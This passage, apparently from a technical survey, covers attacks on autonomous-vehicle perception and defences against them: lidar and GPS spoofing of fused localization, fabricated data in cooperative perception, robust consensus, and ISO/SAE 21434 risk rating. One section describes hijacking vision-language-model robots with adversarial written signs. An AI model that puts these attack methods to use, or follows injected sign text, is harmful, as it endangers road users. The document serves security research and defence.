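The attacks described so far target single frames, so software can require an object to persist for several frames before responding to it. Because a real car does not suddenly appear 5 m ahead, software can also check whether the object could have reached its position without the sensors detecting it on the way. Requiring half a second of persistence would reject Nassi's 125-millisecond sign, but it would also delay every genuine emergency stop by half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m.

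An attacker can respond by keeping the false object in view. On a billboard, this only means displaying the sign for longer, although people are then more likely to notice it. For lidar, Cao et al. (2019) took patterns that had worked in one frame and applied them to the next 15, about a second and a half of driving. Patterns of 60 points still succeeded more than 75% of the time on average.

A stricter persistence rule gives more protection against such an attack. If each frame independently has a 75% chance of containing the false car, a rule that requires a detection in all of five frames would accept it 24% of the time, and one that requires three out of five would accept it 90% of the time. Designers tend to prefer the looser rule because the network sometimes misses real cars. In practice, detections of the false car are likely to cluster, so the strict rule would probably stop fewer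 attacks than this calculation suggests.

A check on the object's path is harder for the attacker to defeat. A convincing false car would have to enter the scene at a distance or from behind something, then approach at a believable speed. Petit and colleagues had struggled to give their false walls a steady track. A path check can still miss false objects, because a car cannot safely ignore every object without a history. A real pedestrian, for example, can step out from behind a parked van.

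### What fusion prevents

Many researchers have proposed sensor fusion as the defense against attacks on a single sensor. Its protection is easiest to measure in localization. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested Apollo's localization software, which combines GPS, motion sensors and lidar scans matched to a detailed map. The software uses a Kalman filter and an innovation gate of the kind described earlier, and its published error on real roads is about 5 cm.

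The team assumed that the attacker controls the position the GPS receiver reports and can make its stated accuracy look normal. The attacker aims to push the car sideways. On a local road, an error of about 0.9 m takes a car off the road surface and one of about 2.4 m puts it on the wrong side. On a highway, the figures are about 1.9 m and 2.9 m.

Shen's team searched exhaustively for the most harmful false positions in many ten-second windows of a recorded drive. In 76% of the windows, even the best attack moved the estimate less than 0.9 m. In artificial data without sensor noise, no attack moved it more than 7.6 cm. The gate kept the first false reading from moving the estimate more than about 6 cm, and the lidar then supplied five correct positions before the next GPS reading.

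This does protect against an attacker who doesn't plan carefully. Random false positions sent for up to two minutes drove the car off the road in only 3.7% of attempts and onto the wrong side in 0.2%. But the protection depends on careful engineering. The same random attack drove the car off the road at least 95% of the time when used against two fusion programs designed for general robotics, whose normal errors on this drive were already more than a metre.

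Fusion can also filter out a simple phantom. If the software requires an object to appear in both the lidar and camera data, it will discard a car that a lidar attack creates on an empty road. It would also discard a phantom that appears only in the camera image.

### What fusion makes harder

In the remaining 24% of windows, the attack could cause an error of 0.9 m or more in Apollo's localization, and in 14% the error exceeded 2 m. In these cases the error grew exponentially because the filter had started to reject the lidar data.

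The earlier example of two position sensors helps to explain this. There, the spoofed sensor stayed 1 m ahead of the prediction, and an honest sensor with the same gain of 0.2 kept the error to 1 m. Now let the filter trust the spoofed sensor more, with a gain of 0.4, and leave both gates slightly wider than 1 m. Each update changes the error e by

0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × e

At e = 1 the change is still positive, so the error passes 1 m on the fourth update. The unspoofed reading is then too far from the estimate, and its gate rejects it. Nothing corrects the drift after that, so the error grows by 0.4 m at every update, or 4 m a second. In a real filter the gate widths change along with the gains, but the gates can still reject the unspoofed reading and accept the spoofed one.

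Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They compared the vulnerable windows with the others and found that it arose mainly when the filter's position estimate was unusually uncertain at the start, or when lidar matching produced low-confidence results during the attack. Both conditions occur in normal driving because of sensor noise and matching errors. The filter then gives more weight to GPS, as it should if the GPS signal is genuine.

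The attacker cannot observe the filter's uncertainty directly, so Shen's team designed an attack, FusionRipper, that infers it from how the car drives. The attacker follows the car and first adds a small constant error to its GPS position. Most of the time the car stays near the centre of its lane. If it drifts noticeably, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, and the attacker then increases the error rapidly. Results on the recorded drive show that both stages are necessary.

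| Attack on Apollo's fused position, lasting up to two minutes | Off the road | Onto the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Constant error only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing error only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Constant error, then growing error | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Across six recorded drives, the complete attack succeeded at least 97% of the time for the off-road goal and 91.3% for the wrong-way goal. The attack failed in many individual windows, but the attacker has two minutes to wait for a vulnerable one. If 24% of ten-second windows are vulnerable and the windows are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve is vulnerable is 96%. A tester who tried only single ten-second attacks would therefore find Apollo's localization fairly secure, even though an attacker with two minutes would usually succeed.

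The highest success rates depend on hindsight, because the team tried all the settings on each drive and then chose the best. When it chose the settings using other drives by the same vehicle, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. An attacker would need up to half a day of trials with a car of the same model, for example by ordering robotaxi rides. The attacker would also have to follow the victim closely and track its position to within centimetres, which the team considers realistic for someone who owns a self-driving car. When the team tripled the expected errors in the attacker's measurements, the success rates on one drive fell to 84.3% and 74.2%.

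Shen's team did not attack a real car. In five of the six drives they lacked the map needed for lidar matching, so they used the true position instead of a lidar estimate, which should make the attack harder. In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the attack made the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The perception software did not prevent these collisions, because Apollo used it to detect obstacles and relied on localization alone to stay in its lane.

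Deceiving a fused object detector also takes more preparation. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that the usual argument for fusion assumes nobody can attack all the sensors at once. They designed one object whose shape misleads the camera and the lidar together, so that the car may fail to detect it. They 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors, and they report that the attack works with the victim car in different positions and transfers between fusion algorithms.

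Designing such an object is difficult because a small change in shape may have no effect on the data or may change it suddenly. A laser pulse either hits an edge or misses it, and the software then counts points in cells. Optimization normally relies on smooth changes to determine how to adjust a shape, so the team had to build a method that works around these jumps. Once someone has the design, though, using it takes little more than placing an object on the road, with no need to aim a laser or synchronize a signal.

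### What fusion merely moves

Fusion software needs a rule for when sensors disagree about whether an object is present, for example when a camera detects one and a lidar does not.

| Rule for reporting an object | To add a false object | To hide a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect it | Deceive both | Deceive either one |
| One sensor is enough | Deceive either one | Deceive both |
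| Two out of three sensors must detect it | Deceive any two | Deceive any two |

With two sensors, a fusion rule that stops phantom obstacles makes real ones easier to hide, and vice versa. A developer who tests a fused system only against false cars may therefore choose a rule that makes the removal attack in *You Can't See Me* easier. A third independent sensor removes this trade-off, but only if no single object or signal can deceive two of the three. Learned fusion combines features from the sensors with weights that depend on the training data, so testers cannot tell from the design alone which sensor's data will determine the result when they disagree.

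Sensors can appear to agree and still support a false conclusion. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), by Hallyburton and colleagues, presents an attack that adds a few dozen false lidar points in line with a real object. An ordinary camera image shows the direction of a car but doesn't measure its distance. Everything that could appear inside a given rectangle of the image lies in a frustum, a region that starts at the camera and widens with distance. False points anywhere in the car's frustum line up with the car in the image, so the image seems consistent with them.

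Suppose a real car is 30 m away and the attacker places false lidar points at 10 m in the same direction. The lidar data now suggest a car at 10 m, and the camera shows a car in that direction. The attacker has changed the car's apparent distance without interfering with the camera.

Hallyburton and colleagues found this weakness in three types of lidar-only detector and in five models that combine camera and lidar. Between them, the five models fuse data using labels attached to the image, features inside the network and tracked objects. The attacker needs no knowledge of the perception algorithm, but needs a real object in the right direction and enough control over the laser to place points in line with it.

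Apparent size offers a partial check on distance. A car 1.8 m wide fills about 3.4° of the view at 30 m and about 10° at 10 m, so the false distance in the example should not match the car's apparent size. But vehicles differ in width, and if the software allows for anything from 1.6 to 2.5 m, the farthest distance that fits an image is over 50% greater than the nearest. This leaves the attacker considerable freedom in choosing a false distance.

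A successful defence can also change the attack's effect without ending it. Shen's team suggest, but did not test, comparing the fused position with the lane markings that a camera detects, which should reveal that the car is leaving its lane. The check would have to allow for intended lane changes and worn markings, and attackers can deceive lane cameras too. Even if it caught every attack, the car would still not know its true position. It might stop on a highway because it could not safely find the hard shoulder, so an attacker who could no longer steer the car could still strand it.

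### Guarantees and the state of the evidence in 2026

A defence that stops a few attacks may fail against a different one. Certified fusion is meant to avoid this by proving that no attack within stated limits can change the combined result. The simplest version is the majority vote among independent sensors described earlier.

Learned detectors need a different construction. For example, software can sort a scene's lidar points into 400 groups by a fixed rule that depends only on each point's position. A network then classifies each group separately, and the majority vote decides the result. Each added point belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 300 for a clear road and 100 for a car, an attacker must add at least 100 points to produce a tie, whatever the attacker knows about the network.

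The proof covers only attacks within its limit, and Sun's attacker, who could add 200 points, exceeds the limit in this example. Splitting the data into small groups also makes each judgement less accurate, so stronger guarantees tend to reduce ordinary performance. For a fused system, the proof must state a limit for every sensor, such as a number of lidar points and a number of image pixels. These limits suit a weak laser or a small sticker reasonably well, but a 3D-printed object changes as many points and pixels as it covers, so it may exceed them.

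Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025, few of which involved attacks on fusion. They found that researchers in 16 of the studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they had studied, let alone one designed to target fusion. The reviewers also criticized a bias towards short evaluations and a lack of defences that check whether the sensors are consistent with one another.

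The review argues that attacks using physical objects are more accessible than lidar and radar spoofing, which need specialized equipment and often detailed knowledge of the target. It classes most attacks on fusion as physical-object attacks. If fusion makes laser spoofing less useful, attackers may turn to objects that every sensor records accurately.

Khan and his co-authors also simulated a combined attack of their own, in which infrared light deceives the camera while a laser deceives the lidar. They report that the coordinated signals produced a phantom object with high confidence. The simulation used only digital data. It supports their claim that fusion logic can accept false camera and lidar data that agree, but whether anyone could aim both signals at a moving car and keep them aligned remains untested.

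## False reports from other agents and false text in the scene, from 2020

If a car accepts observations from other vehicles, an attacker can send it a well-formed message with false contents instead of aiming a laser at the moving car. The attacker can also write something false on a sign, which the car's camera will record accurately. Neither attack involves a counterfeit sensor signal, so a defence has to judge whether the content is true.

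### What connected vehicles share

Cooperative perception takes three forms, depending on what the vehicles share. In early fusion, vehicles exchange raw sensor data, usually lidar points, and the receiver adds them to its own before detecting objects. In intermediate fusion, they exchange feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network calculates partway through detection. In late fusion, each vehicle detects objects on its own and sends only a list of boxes giving the objects' positions and sizes.

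Raw data keep the most information but take up a lot of radio capacity. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 MB per lidar frame. Bounding boxes are small but leave out anything the sender failed to recognize. Most recent research therefore concentrates on feature maps.

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, presented at USENIX Security in 2024, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) measured what one dishonest participant can do in each form. They assume an attacker who controls a participating car, can change its software and outgoing data, and knows the perception model because the car carries a copy.

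The false data has to look physically plausible and arrive on time. A lidar produces a new frame about every 100 milliseconds, and the attacker cannot wait for the other vehicles' current data. The attack therefore computes the false data from the previous frame and moves it to where the target should now be.

In early fusion, the team added a car by calculating where the attacker's own laser beams would hit a 3D model of one and substituting those points for the real ones. Erasing a car was harder because honest vehicles still contributed points from its surface. Replacing the attacker's points with bare road worked only 5% of the time. The team did much better with denser false points on a shape designed to keep the detector from recognizing a car. For intermediate fusion, they adjusted the feature map in a 5 m square around the target.

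They ran each attack on 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected vehicles.

| Form of sharing | False object added | Real object erased |
|---|---|---|
| Early (lidar points) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate (feature maps) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late (boxes) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The late-fusion results follow from the rule for combining reports, which accepts an object if even one vehicle reports it. An attacker can therefore easily add a false object but cannot remove one that an honest vehicle reports. The figures for added objects are somewhat generous because the team counted any overlap between the false box and the target area as a success.

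Zhang, Jin and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars at a test site and ran the attacks on the recordings. In one scenario, a false vehicle appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and the Apollo driving software stopped to give way to it. In another, the attack hid an approaching car for 45 frames while the victim car pulled out. The approaching car reappeared in the last five frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision, which happened only in software.

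### Checking reports against each other

The same team proposed a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and shares the resulting map. CAD raises an alarm if the fused result contains a car where an honest vehicle measured free road, or no object where one measured an obstacle. It caught 81% to 84% of the team's simulated attacks, depending on the type. The abstract gives a higher overall rate, 91.5%, with a false positive rate of 3%.

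CAD works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the area in question. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m. A car whose only connected neighbour is the attacker would have to rely on its own sensors, which cannot check a report about a hidden pedestrian.

Checks designed for a single vehicle's lidar work less well here, because the attacker calculates his data and can make them obey the physical rules. CARLO, which checks for empty space behind and inside an object, initially detected 77.7% of the early-fusion attacks. When the team stopped the false laser beams from passing through solid surfaces, CARLO did little better than guessing, and over 70% of the attacks still succeeded. Majority voting can fail because a dishonest car can send false data to the victim and correct data to everyone else, who will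 then find nothing wrong.

### Attention and small shifts

Many networks for intermediate fusion use attention, which weights each vehicle's features by a learned relevance score. If vehicle i has score sᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the vehicles. Three vehicles with equal scores each get a weight of one third. If one of them raises its score by 3, its weight rises to 91%, leaving 9% for the other two together.

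Wang and colleagues designed an attack, SOMBRA, that draws attention to the attacker's features while suppressing the detection of real objects. They tested it on four fusion algorithms with simulated driving data and report a 99% success rate, both for erasing chosen objects and for erasing as many as possible, with less than 1% perturbation strength.

SOMBRA also needs only the victim's messages, whereas earlier attacks needed those of every vehicle that communicated with the victim, some of which may be out of a real attacker's range. But it assumes white-box access to the perception model. Wang and colleagues argue that manufacturers may share models so that their cars can work together, and that an attacker could extract one from a captured car. Attacks prepared on a different model still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

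Their defence, LUCIA, compares the vehicles' feature maps, assigns each vehicle a trust score and gives less attention to those with low scores. It succeeded against about 95% of targeted attacks, and against more than 90% when the attacker adapted to it.

An attacker can evade such a comparison with small changes. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shift a real car's apparent position by up to half a metre per frame, without adding or removing any cars. If the shifts move the car steadily towards the victim's lane, the tracking software registers sideways motion, the prediction software extends it into a lane change that never happens, and the victim brakes.

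CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m² to allow for ordinary errors. Moving a 4.5 m long car sideways by half a metre makes it overlap only 2.25 m² of free road, so CAD ignores the shift. LUCIA calculates its trust score over the whole feature map, which has about 140,000 locations, and the attack changes only about 50 of them. Existing defences caught fewer than 13% of these attacks.

In a driving simulator that let the victim react, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. A version that shifted an approaching car away from the victim's lane increased the risk of collision in 40% of scenarios. The team's defence, which looks for anomalies only around objects that affect the victim's driving, caught 58% to 84% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 5%.

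An error is less dangerous when it is hidden where nobody can check it. In *Pretend Benign*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) present an attacker that poses as an honest participant to get past consensus checks. Zhang, Zhang and Mao point out that this attack places errors in the victim's blind spots, and that in a typical case the nearest error was more than 20 m away. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack that searches for where and when a defence is weakest, which cut the success rates of leading defences by up to 62%.

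### How one false report spreads

Agents also pass on estimates built from other agents' reports, so a single false report can reach the same agent by several routes. Suppose agent A sends agents B and C a false position for an object. B has no reading of its own, but passes A's figure to C as if it were B's own reading. C then counts one false report as two independent observations. As with the repeated false reading in the first worked example, C's estimate moves further from the truth while its confidence grows.

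Agents can prevent this by recording where each piece of information came from. If they can't track sources, they can use a cautious fusion rule that does not treat agreement between reports as extra evidence. Either method stops C from counting the false report twice, but C still has to decide whether to believe it.

Discarding extreme values is a simple way to limit a lying agent's influence. Suppose five agents measure the position of an object that is at 10 m. Four report 9.8, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2 m, and the fifth reports 20 m. The table also covers the case where the agent that reported 10.2 m lies too.

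| Rule | One agent reports 20 m | Two agents report 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Average all five | 12.0 m | 14.0 m |
| Discard the highest and lowest, then average | 10.1 m | 13.3 m |
| Discard the two highest and two lowest | 10.1 m | 10.1 m |

If there are no more liars than values discarded at each end, the result always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. A liar who knows the rule can report something more believable than 20 m, but with one value discarded at each end, a single liar cannot move the result outside the range from 9.93 to 10.07 m.

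In many groups the agents repeat the averaging until they agree, a process called consensus. If they use the plain average and one agent keeps falsely reporting 20 m, the other agents' estimates rise to 12 m, then 13.6 m, and reach 18.9 m after ten rounds. Eventually the whole group agrees on 20 m.

Discarding extremes is harder when each agent hears only its neighbours. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc and colleagues, 2013) analysed a rule in which each agent ignores up to F reports above its own value and up to F below it, then averages the rest with its own. If no honest agent has more than F dishonest neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust, the honest agents are certain to agree on a value within the range of their starting values. A network is (2F + 1)-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2F + 1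 or more neighbours outside that group.

Five agents that all receive each other's reports meet this condition for F = 1. A network can fail it even if every agent has several neighbours. For example, two groups of four agents might start at 0 m and 10 m, with each agent receiving reports from the rest of its group and from one agent in the other. With F = 1, every agent discards its only outside report as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though every report is true.

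The guarantee depends on the honest agents' starting values, so if one satellite spoofer has deceived them all, they will agree on a false position. The designer also has to assume a value for F, like the number of corrupted sensors in the redundancy bound for a single agent. Consensus requires several agents to measure the same quantity, but cooperative perception is most useful when only one vehicle can detect the hazard.

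### Trust scores and a fleet of taxis

A trust score uses an agent's past reports to judge its next one. MATE, by Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), checks whether the agents' boxes are consistent and uses the results to update a Bayesian estimate of trust. Zhang, Zhang and Mao note that MATE treats overlapping boxes as a match, so a small shift counts as normal behaviour. An agent that shifts objects slightly could therefore keep a good score.

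False position reports can also disrupt a fleet that never shares sensor data. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) simulates autonomous taxis in central San Francisco, with demand based on real taxi records. A central server assigns passengers based on the positions the taxis report. A dishonest taxi reports that it is at a pickup point that an honest taxi is about to reach. The server then assigns the passenger to the dishonest taxi, which never serves them.

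Thirty-five taxis that reported their true positions could handle the demand on their own. Adding one that reported false positions made the fleet unstable, because the server kept giving it jobs that it would not do. This happened even when the team limited how far the reported position could be from the true one, as long as the limit was loose enough.

A fleet is "unstable" here if the number of waiting passengers plus all cancellations so far has a long-run average that grows without limit. Even one extra cancellation a day, continuing forever, would make a fleet unstable, so the result shows lasting harm but not necessarily a collapse of the service. The simulated taxi both lied about its position and refused its jobs, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the false position alone.

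Francos and colleagues proposed a monitor that removes a taxi if either of two checks gives strong evidence against it. One estimates how reliable its reported position is, using a model based on real GPS spoofing data from drones and ground robots. It catches large lies early but is weak against small ones. The other check tracks whether the taxi completes its jobs, with the score

trust = α / (α + β)

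α and β both start at 1. Each completed pickup adds 0.25 to α, and each penalty for an expired request or a missed pickup adds 0.25 to β. The monitor removes a taxi when its score falls to 0.1 with enough statistical confidence. A taxi that never completes a pickup therefore needs at least 32 penalties before this check removes it.

An attacker that misbehaved less consistently could avoid removal. With these settings, a taxi that completed one pickup for every eight penalties would keep its score above 0.1 indefinitely. Francos and colleagues left testing of taxis that mix good and bad service to future work. Their position check also needs a trusted reference position. The simulation used the true position, but a real fleet would need an independent source that the attacker could not also corrupt.

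Using both checks gave the lowest cost and left the fewest dishonest taxis in service. Removing the dishonest taxis did not undo the earlier damage. A fleet with 49 honest taxis recovered more easily than one with 35 because it had spare capacity to clear the backlog.

### What authentication settles

Vehicles can sign their messages digitally to keep out strangers and prevent tampering on the way. A valid signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't been changed since, but not that the message is true. A dishonest sender can falsify the data before signing them, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out. An honest sender may also be wrong. For example, a ship with a spoofed satellite receiver broadcasts a false position.

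Secure hardware could protect the perception software in each car from alteration, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider it difficult to deploy and vulnerable to attacks that exploit unintended information leaks. It also would not help if false data entered through the sensor.

The defences above still need authentication. Discarding one extreme value from each end gives no protection if a single attacker can pose as three agents (a Sybil attack). If each vehicle can get only one certificate, the number of agents sending false reports depends on how many vehicles the attacker controls. Francos and colleagues assume this restriction when they rule out false identities. Signed messages also let an operator trace a false report and exclude its sender.

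The studies differ in how many compromised agents they assume and why.

| Study | Compromised agents | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | One, with a second in some tests | Controlling every vehicle around the victim on a busy road would be impractical and too expensive |
| Wang and colleagues | One | A compromised car with valid credentials is a recognized threat |
| Zhang, Zhang and Mao | At least one | The attacker takes part with a car he controls and a valid identity |
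| Francos and colleagues | One or more, added to 35 honest taxis | A deliberate stress test, with the number varied |
| LeBlanc and colleagues | Up to F neighbours of each honest agent | None, since the designer sets F |

These are good reasons to expect that an attacker could control one vehicle, but they don't explain why he would stop at one. A software flaw shared by every car of one model could give him many at once. In the tests by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, a second attacker reduced CAD's detection rate by about 5% but raised the attack's success rate by only about 2% to 5%, because one attacker was already enough in most cases. They did not test an attacker who controlled a majority of the vehicles, and they acknowledge that majority voting is of limited use for identifying attackers if most cars on the road are not honest.

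### Written signs as instructions

An attacker may not need to control any agent if the target can read text in its surroundings. Some newer robots and vehicles plan with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can produce a plan in words. Both the operator's instructions and the words in the camera image influence that plan, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. It may treat a sentence on a board as a command or as a fact about the scene.

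False text in the scene gives the attacker more choice than the phantom road signs of the previous section. Software that recognizes only standard signs can respond to a false stop sign by stopping, but a model that understands language can respond to any sentence, including one that gives a false reason to continue.

Burbano and colleagues (2025) used an automated search in *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI") to find wording for signs that would lead a vision-language model to choose the attacker's action. They tested the signs on a drone looking for an emergency landing place, a driving system, a system that tracks objects from the air, and a real robotic vehicle. The signs outperformed earlier attacks. The test on a real vehicle matters because a printed sign has to remain readable as distance, angle and light change, and a test on edited images may not show whether it does.

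Li and colleagues separate attacks on a robot's perception from attacks on its reasoning and planning. A false sign is mainly an attack on reasoning and planning, because the camera image is correct and the model may read every word accurately. An agent with a long-term memory might also store the false statement and act on it later, somewhere else. Li and colleagues list corrupted memory as a cause of repeated unsafe behaviour.

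Most of the defences described so far do not address this attack. An innovation gate compares numbers with a prediction, so it cannot check a sentence. A lidar can confirm that the board exists but not that its message is true. The check that Nassi and colleagues designed for projected images looks for signs that an object is not physically present, and a printed board is.

The agent cannot ignore all text, because temporary signs may warn of a closed bridge or a flooded road. A designer could let unverified text make the agent more cautious but never less cautious. A car would then slow down for a handwritten warning but would still stop at a red light, even if the text on a board permitted it to go. An attacker could still use false warnings to stop the car or send it on a detour.

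A separate obstacle detector that does not process language would add protection against collisions. If an attacker put up a sign marking a crowded square as safe for landing, the detector could still stop a drone from landing when it found people below. It would not help if the attacker used a sign to divert the drone to an empty roof, because the roof would have no obstacles to detect.

Anyone can write a sign, so the difficult part of the attack is finding words that change what the agent does. The attacker may know the target's model, may have a similar one to practise on, or may have to guess. A test with a fixed list of phrases covers only the attacker who guesses. To cover one who can practise, testers have to search for effective wording against the agent under test, as in *CHAI*. The result may change whenever the developer updates the model.

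## How standards rate an attacker, from 2021

A car manufacturer has to decide which attackers its cars should withstand, and UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, requires it to justify that decision to an approval authority. To get type approval (official permission to sell a vehicle model), the manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to the whole vehicle (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). It must also renew the certificate for that system every three years (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025, *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The European Union has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

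An annex to the regulation lists threats that the assessment has to consider, including spoofed messages, such as GNSS messages, and a single attacker who poses as many vehicles. It also mentions interference with sensors. Its countermeasure for spoofed messages is for the vehicle to verify their authenticity and integrity. A car can do this for Galileo's navigation data, but not for ordinary civil GPS signals or the light that returns to a lidar.

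The regulation requires a risk assessment but does not specify a method. Manufacturers usually take theirs from ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021). The standard applies to vehicles in series production and excludes prototypes, so an experimental self-driving car can fall outside it. It expresses risk as a combination of impact and "attack feasibility", which is how easily someone could carry out a given attack. The feasibility rating therefore reflects an engineer's opinion of the attacker, and it affects what the manufacturer builds and tests.

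### From asset to test

Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) point out in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard sets out the steps of a threat analysis but not how to perform them. The table applies these steps to the phantom car from the earlier sections, where the attacked car brakes automatically for obstacles its lidar detects.

| Step | What the analysts record | Phantom car |
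|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something of value, and the property that needs protection | The lidar's point cloud, which has to be genuine |
| Damage scenario | The harm to road users if the asset loses that property | The car brakes hard on a clear motorway and another car hits it from behind |
| Threat scenario | What could cause the loss | Someone adds false points that the software detects as a car |
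| Attack path | The actions the attacker has to carry out | Study a lidar of the same model, wait by the road, synchronize with a passing car's lidar and keep the light on it |
| Feasibility | High, medium, low or very low | Depends on the assessor, as shown below |
| Risk value | A number from 1 to 5, based on impact and feasibility | Depends on the feasibility |
| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | Require a second sensor to confirm the obstacle |
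| Test | Evidence that the treatment works | Try the attack on the finished car |

Analysts rate the impact of the damage separately for safety, money, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. Suppose they rate this collision as major because they expect serious injuries that people would probably survive.

Feasibility is rated for each attack path, and one threat can have several paths. Benyahya and colleagues analysed the driving computer of an automated public transport vehicle. They used a software tool to identify 550 threats, which they filtered and grouped into 40 scenarios. For one spoofing scenario, they drew a tree with six attack paths, including one in which the attacker inserts false satellite positions on the vehicle's internal network. An antenna that detects counterfeit radio signals would not protect against that path. If several paths lead to the same threat, the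 standard suggests using the feasibility of the easiest one.

Many paths also consist of several steps. *E-safety vehicle intrusion protected applications* (EVITA), an older European project that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, gives such a path the rating of its hardest step. An attack that has to deceive a camera and a lidar together is therefore rated as feasible as the harder deception. Aiming both signals at a moving car and keeping them consistent could be much harder than either deception alone, so the rule may overrate the attack's feasibility. Analysts can also underrate it if they forget the 3D-printed object that misled both sensors in a single step. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) also recommends rating individual steps before combining them, on the grounds that direct judgements of a whole attack tree are often unreliable.

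The amount of work required depends on the risk value. For threats with a risk value of 1, ISO/SAE 21434 allows a manufacturer to omit the standard's requirements for the security concept, product development and final validation. The manufacturer still has to treat any remaining risk, but may do so less rigorously. Even for higher values, the standard's testing requirements are very general, according to Wooderson's (2025) presentation on the drafting group's work, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*. The group has been preparing a technical report with further guidance on testing since October 2023.

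### Points for an attacker's effort

Attack potential is the most detailed of the standard's three example methods for rating feasibility. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating the security of computer products. Analysts score five things an attacker needs and add up the points. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
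| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A higher total means a harder attack. Attack feasibility is high for totals up to 13 points, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more.

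Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the item reflects how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. The window of opportunity covers what kind of access the attacker needs and for how long. No factor covers motive or the risk of being caught, so the total measures what an attack demands of the attacker, not how likely anyone is to try it.

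The points rise unevenly. An attack that takes up to six months gets 13 more points than one that takes up to a month, which is more than the medium and low classes span together. EVITA gives 10 points for six months, where the standard gives 17. An attack that takes six months, proficient skill and specialized equipment, but no secret knowledge or special access, totals 24 points in the standard and 17 in EVITA. Both scales have a class boundary at 20, so the same attack is low in the standard and medium in EVITA.

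### Two assessors and one laser

Suppose two assessors score the phantom car. They agree that research papers describe the attack, that the attacker needs an expert's skill and specialized equipment, and that preparation takes up to a month. They disagree only about the window of opportunity.

| Factor | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 |
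| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 24 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Low |
| Risk value for a major impact | 3 | 2 |

A reasons that anyone may stand beside a public road, and that an attacker who misses one car can try the next. B reasons that the attacker has to hit a small, moving sensor and keep the light on it, which Petit and colleagues expected to be difficult. Both are right about the facts, but A takes the "window" to mean access to the road, while B takes it to mean a hit on the sensor. The example scale was not made for attacks that need no access to the vehicle.

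The window of opportunity factor also causes problems outside laser attacks. Breier and Hou cite an industry study by Greiner and colleagues, which found that analysts differ widely in how they understand the factor. In another study, Kamtam and colleagues found that it does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, and they estimated it by simulation instead of expert judgement.

The six-point difference can determine whether the car gets any protection. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. A company with that rule would reduce the risk under A's rating but accept it under B's.

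Ratings of the same lidar, car and road can differ further if assessors also disagree about the attacker's time and skill. If B also thinks that the attacker would need several months to get around the lidar's random timing, elapsed time gets 17 points instead of 4. The total rises to 37, the feasibility falls to very low and the risk value to 1, so the manufacturer may skip much of the standard. A third assessor might assume an attacker with only proficient skill who copies a published attack within a week. If this assessor shares A's view of the window, the total is 12, the feasibility is high and the risk value is 4.

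A team could measure some of this by driving past a laser at several speeds and recording how long the beam stays on the lidar, which would give A and B better evidence for their arguments. They would still have to decide whether to assume an attacker who invents the method or one who copies it, because experiments can't settle that.

### Rating by distance

The standard's other two example methods pay more attention to where the attacker is. One uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for rating software flaws, and calculates

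E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

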